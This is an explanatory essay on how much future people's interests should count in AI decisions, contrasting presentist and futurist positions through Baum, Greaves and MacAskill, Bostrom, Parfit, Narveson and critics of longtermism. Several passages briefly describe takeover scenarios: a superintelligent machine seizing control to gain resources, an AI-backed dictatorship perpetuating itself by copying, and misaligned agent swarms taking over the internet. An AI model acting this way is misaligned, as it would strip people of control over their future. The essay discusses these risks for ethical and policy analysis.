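# Presentists and futurists: how much future people's interests should count in decisions about AI

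## Who presentists and futurists are, and what divides them

Presentists and futurists are two groups who disagree about which kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve attention now. Presentists want to focus on systems that exist or will exist soon, while futurists want to focus on much more powerful systems that could transform the world. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, set out the division under these names in 2018. The terms can also describe moral positions, in which case presentists give people alive now more weight than people who will live later, while futurists give later people comparable weight. Someone can be a presentist in one sense and a futurist in the other.

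### A delay and the people it affects

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic put off the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, to make time to work on safety and security, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive had already argued for a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Suppose a government can hold back one very powerful system for a year, and researchers would spend that year making it safer.

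Delaying an AI system by a year for safety work would harm some people alive now. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a patient whose cure arrives a year late may die waiting. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the delay would let workers keep jobs the system would have taken a little longer, and everyone alive would benefit if the safety work lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them. People born in 2080 will have the cure whether it comes in 2033 or 2034, so the delay hardly matters to them, but a catastrophe could determine whether they live at all.

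Philosophers distinguish between existing, future and possible people. Existing people are alive at the time of the decision, like the patient. Future people come into existence after it, like the schoolchildren of 2090. Possible people would exist under some of the available choices but not others, like a child who is conceived in 2050 if humanity survives and never conceived if it does not. Many future people are also possible people, and views differ on how to count them. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. On most such views, the patient's death counts against the delay because it is bad for the patient, but if the child of 2050 never exists, that is bad for nobody. On an impersonal view, the welfare of everyone who would ever live counts, whoever they turn out to be, so the loss from human extinction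 includes all the good lives it would prevent.

An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. One AI example in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could recover.

The last term, expected value, is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose eight billion people are alive and a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. The delay then saves 800,000 existing people in expectation. If a million people die because cures arrive late, the delay does more harm than good when only existing people count. It does more good than harm if later lives count equally and extinction would prevent more than two billion of them. But if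 the safety work done in that year cuts the risk by one in a thousand, the delay saves eight million existing people in expectation and is worthwhile even without counting later lives. Whether to delay therefore depends on the size of the risk and what the year achieves, as well as on who counts.

### Baum's two factions

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) attributes to futurists the claim that "attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI" and to presentists the claim that "attention should go to existing and near-term AI." As worded, these claims conflict only to the extent that attention is scarce, and Baum grants that some experts hold both. Baum (2016) drew a sharper contrast in a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. One group wanted action now against machines that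 might be centuries away, because the possible catastrophe was so large, and the other thought the fear speculative and premature.

Futurism is older than presentism. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long, and in 1965 Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which self-improving machines would far surpass human intelligence. When the early predictions failed, most researchers turned to systems built for a single domain, and Baum dates the presentist faction to this shift. Two developments in the 2010s sharpened the division. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, began to produce practical applications, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines far more capable than people.

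Baum says people become futurists for two different reasons. Some want to build a machine with general intelligence, which they see as the field's original dream, and accept that their work may have little practical use for years. They may have no opinion about future generations. Others start from the ethical view that all lives count equally, including future lives, of which there could be a great many. Baum stresses that this ethic is "not fundamentally about AI". It bears on AI only because some AI could change the course of civilization, and AI then competes for attention with nuclear war and global warming. On this view, even a small chance of such a change, decades or centuries from now, would make AI worth attention.

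Presentism, too, has a technical and a social side. Much of it reflects the ordinary culture of AI research, where people prefer systems they can build and test. Baum cites the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson on researchers' fear that work on advanced future AI would "risk losing our respectability". Past cycles of hype and disappointment gave them another reason to keep quiet about the far future. Other presentists care mostly about harm that AI already causes or soon will, such as algorithmic discrimination (the subject of a 2016 article by Kate Crawford that Baum treats as representative), accidents with self-driving cars and job losses.

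Baum based these descriptions on reading and his own dealings with both factions, so they are informed impressions rather than survey findings. If they are roughly right, only the ethical futurists start from a claim about future generations. A computer scientist can dislike speculation without taking a position on whether a person born in 2100 counts for less.

### What the presentists of 2016 argued

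Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the best-known presentist remark when he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars (*Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*). He thought such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", and he named job displacement as the most notable problem AI would really cause. At a conference in March 2016, he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income, or payments to people who study (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

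The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") reproduces a longer version of the Mars remark. In it, Ng allows that Mars may be overpopulated in some hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution, and that this would be a pressing issue. He says only that it is "just not productive to work on that right now", and does not suggest that these deaths would matter less because they come later.

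Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued from a survey that few experts saw a threat to humanity. In March 2016 the field's main American association sent 193 of its fellows one question on his behalf. It asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 who answered chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni reached his conclusion by treating anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

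The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni's conclusion did not follow. They pointed out that the survey never asked about a threat, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" even though he was worried. Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was close, either. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

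Dafoe and Russell seem clearly right that a risk can be important even if it is distant. But their climate comparison is a weaker answer to the question Ng had raised, because people know what to do about climate change decades ahead, which is to emit less, while in 2016 it was much less obvious what early work would make a superintelligence safe. Etzioni did not dismiss the longer term. Inverse quotes him calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. In a later article, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed warning signs that general AI was approaching, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

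These exchanges are dated. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He may be wrong about the date, but anyone who finds it plausible can no longer separate near-term AI from dangerous AI as Ng and Etzioni did.

### Three disagreements under one pair of names

Two people may disagree about the one-year delay because one gives the interests of the people of 2080 the same weight as those of today's patients, while the other gives them less weight or none. This is a moral disagreement, so no forecast would settle it.

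A presentist and a futurist may instead disagree about what anyone can foresee. Both might give great weight to a catastrophe in 2060, but one thinks nobody can say anything useful about the AI of 2060 or about how a year's delay now would affect it.

They may also disagree about what anyone can change. Someone can foresee a danger clearly and have nothing useful to do about it yet. Amodei, for example, writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, whereas the models of 2026 are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His argument resembles Ng's about Mars, except that Amodei thinks the time for useful work has arrived. His reason for the change is the state of the technology, not the value of future people. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also rejects the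 picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers and governments can alter the odds.

People can combine answers to these questions in unfamiliar ways. Someone who weighs all generations equally but distrusts long-range forecasts may spend a career working on biased sentencing software, and so be a presentist in Baum's sense. A person can also care only about those now alive and have good reason to be a futurist in Baum's sense, if they expect transformative AI within five years. Caring about future AI is different from caring about future people, since today's children could live to see much of that AI.

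In practice, people treat these questions as one. *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters, labels an answer "neartermist" if it expresses any of three views: that present people deserve substantially more moral weight, that long-term prediction is too unreliable, or that most long-term interventions do not change the course of events. A reader who sees only the label cannot tell which view the answer expressed.

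When people do give reasons, many concern how well the future can be predicted or influenced. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found five speakers who held that other catastrophic threats outweigh the existential threat from AI, partly because they thought AI takeover speculative or distant. Two others said it was invalid to assign any probability to AI doom. Two more argued that if the risk is centuries away, acting now is unlikely to affect it and later people will be better placed to act. These numbers are very small, but none of the arguments needs the premise that later people matter less. Neither do the views of the European experts in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), which put several rounds of questions to a panel. Several of them said that near- to mid-term risks to society worried them more than long-term existential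 ones, and 55% of the panel was especially concerned about concentration of power.

### Four dimensions behind "near-term" and "long-term"

The words "near-term" and "long-term" have a similar fault. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the terms combine four dimensions, each a matter of degree.

Researchers can study the capabilities of today's systems or of much more advanced ones, and they can study impacts that are immediate or far in the future. People easily confuse these two distinctions, and Prunkl and Whittlestone think this has harmed the field because it obscures the long-run effects of present systems. Their examples are injustices from current algorithms that might become irreversible inequality, and applications that need large amounts of data and are already changing privacy norms. Most of their own work is on the medium- to long-term impacts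 of near- to medium-term capabilities, because others have neglected this area.

Certainty is about how well anyone understands an issue. For example, accidents with self-driving cars are a fairly definite problem, while the behaviour of a superintelligence is speculative. Extremity is about whether to study impacts of every size or give priority to those that could be very large. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat both dimensions as motives for choosing a topic. They suspect that the tension between the two drives much of the division, since the most extreme possibilities tend to be the least certain.

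That tension persists between the research communities now known as AI ethics and AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes an ongoing complaint from AI ethics researchers that focusing on improbable but enormous risks takes talent and money away from work on harms already under way. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of the two literatures and found that current and near-term effects on working conditions and the environment feature much more prominently in AI ethics.

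Prunkl and Whittlestone treat whose interests count as a normative question separate from their four dimensions. They ask whether we owe more to people alive today than to people who will live later, or more to the worst off than to everyone else. Someone who puts the worst off first is likely to work on fairness whatever they think about certainty and extremity. Two researchers could study the same advanced systems over the same horizon, agree on every probability, and still disagree about whether a year's delay is worth the deaths of patients during that year.

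## The futurist case: later people count equally, and there may be very many of them

A futurist in the moral sense may favour a year's delay because it could protect everyone who would live afterwards. The argument runs as follows:

1. Equal lives deserve equal weight, whenever people live them.
2. Far more people may live later than are alive now.
3. Some present choices affect how all of those people fare, or whether they live at all.
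4. So those choices matter most.

The conclusion is close to what philosophers call strong longtermism, which makes a stronger claim than plain longtermism. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) describe plain longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which allows for other priorities.

The philosophers Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey argued for equal weight across time. Derek Parfit considered how bad it would be if the later people never lived, and Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many of them there could be. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, tried to show that we can affect their prospects at a reasonable price. The argument also assumes that benefits to different people add up, which is not one of the three listed premises. Someone who denies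 that assumption can accept all three and still reject the conclusion.

### Equal weight across time

Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that, judged impartially, a person's happiness has the same value whenever they live. Ramsey applied the idea to economics in 1928, when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. Greaves and MacAskill cite both among the many writers who reject pure time preference, which means giving a benefit less weight solely because it comes later. They admit that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument.

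Baum argues that future people's interests deserve equal weight because all human lives have equal value. On this view, distance in time is like distance in space, and few people would say that a stranger's pain matters less because she lives 5,000 miles away.

Most people favour the living. In their research summary, *Summary thread*, Schubert, Caviola and colleagues (2025) report that people who put their compatriots before foreigners are also more likely to put current people before future ones. A futurist may take this as a sign that both preferences are the same kind of bias. But the correlation can't show that either is a mistake, and many philosophers defend some partiality towards one's own family or country.

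### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilization is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, so if some people survive, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead.

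Suppose, using made-up round numbers, that eight billion people are alive and that 100 trillion more will live if humanity survives and recovers fully. The smaller war kills 7.92 billion people. The larger one also kills the remaining 80 million and prevents the 100 trillion from living. Counting those prevented lives, the loss of life in going from the smaller war to the larger is more than 12,000 times the loss in going from peace to the smaller war.

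That calculation assumes that the survivors' descendants would rebuild the population, which Alexandrie and Eden question. If the population stayed at 1% of its former level, the smaller war would prevent 99 trillion future lives, and extinction would prevent only one trillion more. Most people's ranking would then be right, even if every future life counts equally.

Alexandrie and Eden looked at three models of how fertility responds to economic conditions. When a disaster kills people but leaves buildings and machines standing, as a pandemic would, only the Malthusian model, in which population grows when resources per person are plentiful, clearly predicts a recovery. When a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models clearly predicts a recovery. A war would probably fall between these cases, since it would destroy cities but leave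 much of the land. Recovery isn't guaranteed, but the models don't prove that a depleted population would stay small for a million years. If the models are right, futurists should worry less about extinction in particular and more about any disaster that permanently shrinks the population.

### Bostrom on speed and safety

Bostrom observed that stars are now giving off energy that could support worthwhile lives. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could sustain ten billion biological humans. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. The figure would be far higher if computers could run conscious minds.

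Bostrom concludes from this that a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices might speed up or slow down space settlement by years or decades. If the usable resources last a billion years, for example, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of them, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of existential risk. A delay of one year wastes only a billionth.

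Ord, another philosopher, reaches a similar conclusion. He draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Reaching every milestone a year sooner shifts the curve earlier, but the gain from doing so doesn't grow with the length of the future, while the gain from avoiding extinction does. If faster progress also brings humanity's end forward, it makes things worse.

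Bostrom did not think that every utilitarian should put safety first. He wrote that on a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, extinction would be bad because it would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion lives then under way. That would be a terrible loss, but roughly comparable to the losses from poverty and disease. If people now alive also have some chance of living long enough to benefit from a far more advanced civilization, someone who held this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first.

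### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill ask the more practical question of how a society should spend its money. They define the far future as everything after some distant date, say 100 years from now. For the near future, they take insecticide-treated bednets to be roughly the most cost-effective spending backed by rigorous evidence. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

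Their main estimate of the number of future people is a trillion trillion, which allows for space settlement and conscious machines. They also test the argument on a much lower figure, 100 trillion, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with ten billion lives per century. Thornley's *Summary* reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at the same rate of ten billion lives per century. Neither assumption seems extravagant. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* points out that some species, such as the horseshoe crab, have survived for hundreds of millions of years.

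For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the risk by one in 100,000. With 100 trillion lives at stake, that equals a billion lives, or one for each dollar, so spending $100 this way does as much good as saving 100 lives, which is 4,000 times as much as spending it on bednets.

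The table compares this with two variations. The figures for existing people are illustrative, based on the assumption that eight billion people are alive and that the catastrophe would kill them all.

| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 |
| AI safety, 100 trillion future people | 100 |
| AI safety, 100 trillion future people, much more pessimistic odds | 0.001 |
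| AI safety, existing people only | 0.008 |

On the 0.1% estimate, AI safety does more good than bednets only if later people count. But Greaves and MacAskill chose that figure to be cautious, and they cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. At 5%, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same $100 would save 0.4 existing people in expectation. A presentist in the moral sense could then favour AI safety too.

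The pessimistic odds are a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, with $1 billion removing only 0.001% of that chance. Greaves and MacAskill think it unreasonable to be so pessimistic about both numbers at once, though they acknowledge that this is contentious. On the low population estimate, $100 saves only about 0.00003 lives if spent on further asteroid detection and 0.02 if spent on pandemic preparedness, both fewer than if spent on bednets. Of their three main examples of what society could fund next, only AI safety beats bednets on that estimate, but it also has the weakest data. Asteroid risk is comparatively easy to measure, while Greaves and MacAskill themselves say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety.

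Their estimate also dates from 2021, when the only major foundation with a strong focus on the subject was spending less than $30 million a year on it. They expect diminishing returns, so the more others have spent since then, the less another billion dollars would achieve.

### Why AI in particular

The predictable effects of most actions shrink over time. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for what they call persistent states, conditions that would probably last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. If the world might soon enter such a state, a small influence now could affect everything that follows.

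AI could lead to extinction, but it could also lead to lasting states in which many people go on living. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, a machine far more capable than people takes control because resources and security help it achieve its goals, whatever they are. In another, an authoritarian country builds such a machine first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers prevent any revolt, and before the leader dies he hands power to an AI that shares his goals. A human dictator's death often gives his subjects a chance to change the regime, but this AI could stay in power indefinitely by copying itself.

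These scenarios also make the argument less dependent on the claim that preventing a person's existence is a loss. An enormous population, perhaps including conscious machines, would exist either way, and the choice would affect how well its members live. It is much less certain that anyone can predict such effects, let alone produce them on purpose.

### Survival and the quality of the future

*Astronomical Waste* treats safety mostly as whether humanity survives with its potential intact. Since 2025, MacAskill and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, have argued that this leaves out too much. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* suggests that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could be.

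MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as the product of Surviving, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. Suppose Surviving is 0.9 and Flourishing is 0.3, where 1 is the best achievable future. Removing all the remaining risk would raise the product from 0.27 to 0.30, while raising Flourishing to 0.4 would raise it to 0.36. These numbers are invented and don't show which improvement is easier to make. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks flourishing is the larger and more neglected problem but probably harder to make progress on, and gives the two roughly equal priority.

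The two aims can conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a case in which terrorists could soon use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the chance of this from 1% to zero. The same government would permanently lower the value of civilization by 5%, through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. Without it, the expected value of the future is 99% of what it could be, and with it the figure is 95%. Someone who always minimised existential risk would choose the world government, even though it is the worse choice.

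One defence of the rule is that nearly all possible futures are either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, so little matters except which group we end up in. Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would converge on the best course over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid finding out. The reply seems right about this case, since a good outcome would depend on what the dictator happened to want.

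This widens what a futurist should care about in AI policy. The development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, could settle who holds power, what legal rights digital minds have and who gets the resources of space. *Beyond Existential Risk* therefore recommends three measures that might not lower the chance of extinction: spreading power over AGI among several countries and companies, encouraging moral reflection before anyone makes irreversible decisions, and writing major treaties so that later governments must reauthorise them.

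### Descendants, stewardship and justice

The argument so far rests mostly on total welfare, but there are other reasons to care about people who will live later. Parfit noted that someone who cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world would also have reason to think extinction far worse than the smaller war, because extinction would end all three for good.

In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh rejects the picture of future people as strangers in a distant galaxy. She argues that we have special responsibilities to future generations because we bring them into existence. Parents owe their children more than they owe other people's children for a similar reason. It is hard to say how far such a duty reaches, because our link to a person born in 2080 is much closer than to one born a million years from now.

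On the stewardship view, we have duties to future people because of what past people left us. Edmund Burke wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. We inherited languages, institutions and medicine from people who expected us to pass them on. On this view, a generation that gambled all of these on one technology would betray those people as well as its successors.

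John Rawls treated the question as one of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked what people would agree to save for their successors if they did not know which generation they belonged to. He concluded that each generation must help to establish and preserve just institutions, but need not keep making its successors richer for ever. An AI-backed dictatorship that nobody could remove would clearly violate that duty, and we can see this without estimating how many people would live under it. However, Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Longtermist political philosophy* that work in this tradition has mainly dealt with the near to medium term, and that almost none of it engages directly with longtermism.

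These arguments support concern for the future more readily than they support the claim that it matters most. Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism. Contractualists ask whether we could justify an action to each person it affects, and many compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. On this approach, a patient who will die without a treatment has a much larger complaint than a future person whose chance of a good life falls by one in 100,000, however many other future people share that small complaint.

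Greaves and MacAskill respond that refusing to add up small benefits would also rule out some plausible duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, yet he may still have had a duty to fight. But they concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. If we know who the patients are when we decide on a delay, the objection keeps much of its force.

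### Present suffering

Baum presents the futurist ethic sympathetically but says that it "can seem harsh in its relentless prioritization of long-term issues". His example is software that US courts used to assess defendants, which led to harsher sentences for African Americans. The injustice is serious, but it may have little effect on the distant future, in which case a strict futurist would put it aside. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that makes racial bias wrong also leads futurists to pass over it.

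Greaves and MacAskill claim that the benefits available now are large and those available to the far future are much larger, so they can fairly deny that they regard present suffering as unimportant. Nor does equal weight make a living person count for less than a later one. But this is little comfort to someone who goes without help. By their own figures, $1 billion spent on bednets would save about 250,000 lives. If it were spent on AI safety instead, there would be a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that it averted no catastrophe.

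A futurist might answer that present injustice can become permanent. If people build biased software into institutions that last for centuries, correcting the software now benefits everyone who would have lived under those institutions. The Forethought work on values and power makes this reply more plausible than it would be if only extinction mattered. Still, the reply gives a reason to help today's victims only when their treatment has lasting consequences, and most people think a wrongly sentenced defendant deserves help anyway.

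*Longtermism and its limits* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes some critics who would therefore give up strict equality and allow special duties to fellow citizens or contemporaries. That may not change the answer, because even if one present life counted for as much as a thousand later ones, the AI spending in Greaves and MacAskill's example would still do four times as much good as bednets. On their pessimistic odds, bednets do more good even if all lives count equally. A moderate preference for the living therefore matters less here than how much safety the money buys. The same post notes that people who reject strong longtermism find it harder to deny that we ought to care about humanity's future.

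### How much the future can demand

If so many lives are at stake, it may seem that people now should give up almost everything for them. A utilitarian who follows Bostrom's ranking of priorities has no obvious reason to give up less. They would always have to weigh spending on a holiday, a concert hall or a pension against a tiny reduction in existential risk.

Greaves and MacAskill defend a more limited duty to choose one of the best options when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious moral prohibition applies. This is compatible with the view that a parent may always save her own child. It also doesn't permit atrocities, and they deny that the long-run benefits of the French Revolution could justify the guillotine. For someone who has already decided how much to give to charity, choosing AI safety over another cause requires no extra sacrifice.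 They accept that there may be a limit to what morality can require, but they think rich societies are far from it.

They also do not claim to know whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world were already spending 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney likewise think that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true. So the case for spending more now does not imply that we should devote most of our resources to the future.

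This is a good answer for a well-off donor or a government that underspends on safety. It is less convincing when the burden of protecting the future falls on people who did not choose to bear it. A patient who dies because a government held back an AI system for a year loses far more than a donor who gives up a holiday.

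## The presentist case: people alive now come first

A presentist in the moral sense thinks that a patient alive today has a stronger claim to help than someone who may live in 2080. There are at least five reasons for putting the living first:

- Nobody gains by coming into existence, so preventing future lives harms no one.
- We owe more to people with whom we have special ties.
- People whom AI systems have wronged have claims of justice that hypothetical benefits cannot outweigh.
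- Present harms are certain, and we know how to remedy many of them.
- Companies can use talk of the future to escape accountability now.

Philosophers and economists developed the arguments about existence and special ties. Critics of the AI industry mostly rely on arguments about justice, certainty and accountability, and many never say how much future people should count.

### Nobody gains by being born

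In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, Narveson (1967) answers the common objection that utilitarianism would oblige us to have as many happy children as possible. He replies that a duty always arises on somebody's account, so we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake. He imagines a king who tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks people make the same mistake when they say that having a happy child increases happiness. The parents may gain, but the child isn't happier than before, because there was no earlier state to compare with.

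He also argues that we can fail in a duty only if there is someone we have failed. If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make his son happy. We ought to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many as possible. But having a child who would be miserable creates a real sufferer whom the parents could have spared. So parents can have a duty not to have a child, but hardly ever a duty to have one. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) later defended this asymmetry at length.

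Broome (2005) quotes Narveson's best-known summary of the idea: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Broome thinks this is our most common intuition about population, and he shares it. Narveson goes further and denies that a universe with people in it is, as such, morally better than one without. On this view, the future lives that extinction would prevent do not make it any worse.

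In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasts "We ought to increase happiness" with the kind of principle Narveson wants, "It is better to do what affects people for the better." In *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, Arrhenius (2003) calls this the person-affecting restriction and adds that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one.

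The restriction is not very controversial when the same people exist in both outcomes. But suppose Peter exists in only one. Some philosophers say that existing is neither better nor worse for him than never existing, so they leave his welfare out. Others say that a good life is no better for him than no life, but a miserable one is worse, so only his misery counts. A weaker view counts everyone's welfare but gives more weight to people who exist in both outcomes.

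Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, tests the strict view with a case he calls Bliss or Hell. We can give everyone in the future either an excellent life or a hellish one. The two futures contain different people, and our own lives go equally well in both. If the welfare of people who exist in only one future doesn't count, neither future is better. Arrhenius finds this so counterintuitive that he doubts anyone has seriously held the view. To avoid this result, a presentist has to count at least future people's misery, and so has some reason to worry about an AI-backed dictatorship that would make its subjects' lives unbearable.

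Narveson's argument is about whether people will exist, not when. It doesn't justify ignoring someone who will be born in 2080 whatever we do, because we can make that person happier or less happy. But most large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so very few of the people alive in 2080 may be people who would have been born whatever we did. This is the source of the non-identity problem.

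### Ties to contemporaries

Economists have also proposed giving later people less weight without ignoring them. *O Repugnance, Where Is Thy Sting?* cites Kenneth Arrow, who proposed discounting future welfare, and Partha Dasgupta, who proposed discounting the welfare of possible people. Arrow favored a discount because he thought morality lets a generation put itself first to some extent, much as it lets a person do so.

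This argument is strongest when a government makes the decision. A government taxes its present citizens, makes them obey its laws and has to answer to them. If it holds back an AI system for a year, a patient who dies waiting for a cure may have helped pay for the public research behind it. The government has no such relationship with someone born in 2500, and it can recognise a special duty to the patient without thinking that the later person's life is worth less.

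But these ties also extend to people not yet born. A woman may feel closer to the grandchild she hopes to have than to a living stranger on another continent, and Unruh's argument that we have special duties to future generations is also based on our relationship to them. So ties support giving people less priority the more distant they are from us, but they are a poor reason to put everyone alive now ahead of everyone not yet born.

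### Wrongs that need a remedy

In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* that warnings about superhuman machines had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called these warnings "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her main concern was that developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see. She also thought AI might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

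A court that gives a defendant a longer sentence because of biased software has wronged him, not just failed to benefit him, and he can demand that it put the wrong right. It would be no answer to tell him that the money was better spent on slightly improving the prospects of a trillion people.

The European organisation AlgorithmWatch set out this view in detail in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights, at least if rights limit what anyone may do, as the philosopher Robert Nozick held. They think longtermist calculations only look neutral, because the lives that extinction would prevent are easy to count, while dignity and justice are hard to quantify and so are left out, even though nobody has shown that they matter less.

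Greaves and MacAskill say that the duty to the future applies only where no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. Loi and colleagues object that this version of the argument still treats people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves. Their objection is a good reason not to violate a defendant's rights for the sake of later generations. It is less clearly a reason for a charity that has wronged nobody to spend its money on fixing biased software rather than on AI safety. Rights are more useful for ruling out certain ways of treating people than for deciding which strangers to help, though a government that licensed the software would owe its victims a remedy. Rights also do not belong only to the living, since a permanent dictatorship would violate the rights of people born under it.

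Some critics make a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes one of its own authors, who says that wealthy parties in the global North try to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The article gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. It questions why existential risk should come first, though it does not dismiss that risk entirely.

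### Harms that people can already see

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) cites the legal scholar Ryan Calo as an example of the presentist emphasis on urgency, for his argument that AI poses "numerous pressing challenges to individuals and society in the very short term". When a harm is already happening, researchers can measure it, find the cause, try a remedy and check whether it worked. AlgorithmWatch, for example, studied language models' safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. A company can correct that and anyone can test the system again before the next election, whereas nobody can test a safeguard against extinction by seeing how often it fails.

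Loi and colleagues object to the probabilities that futurists use. They say expected-value reasoning works best with frequencies from repeated trials, such as coin flips. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe are experts' personal judgments about something that has never happened. Their objection applies to the 5% survey median that Greaves and MacAskill cite, which can change AI safety from a poor investment into a good one for people alive today.

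Their criticism shows that these numbers are unreliable, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. People insure their homes against fire even though most homes never burn down. Insurers know how often houses burn, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Someone who can't estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend guarding against it, and spending nothing means treating it as negligible.

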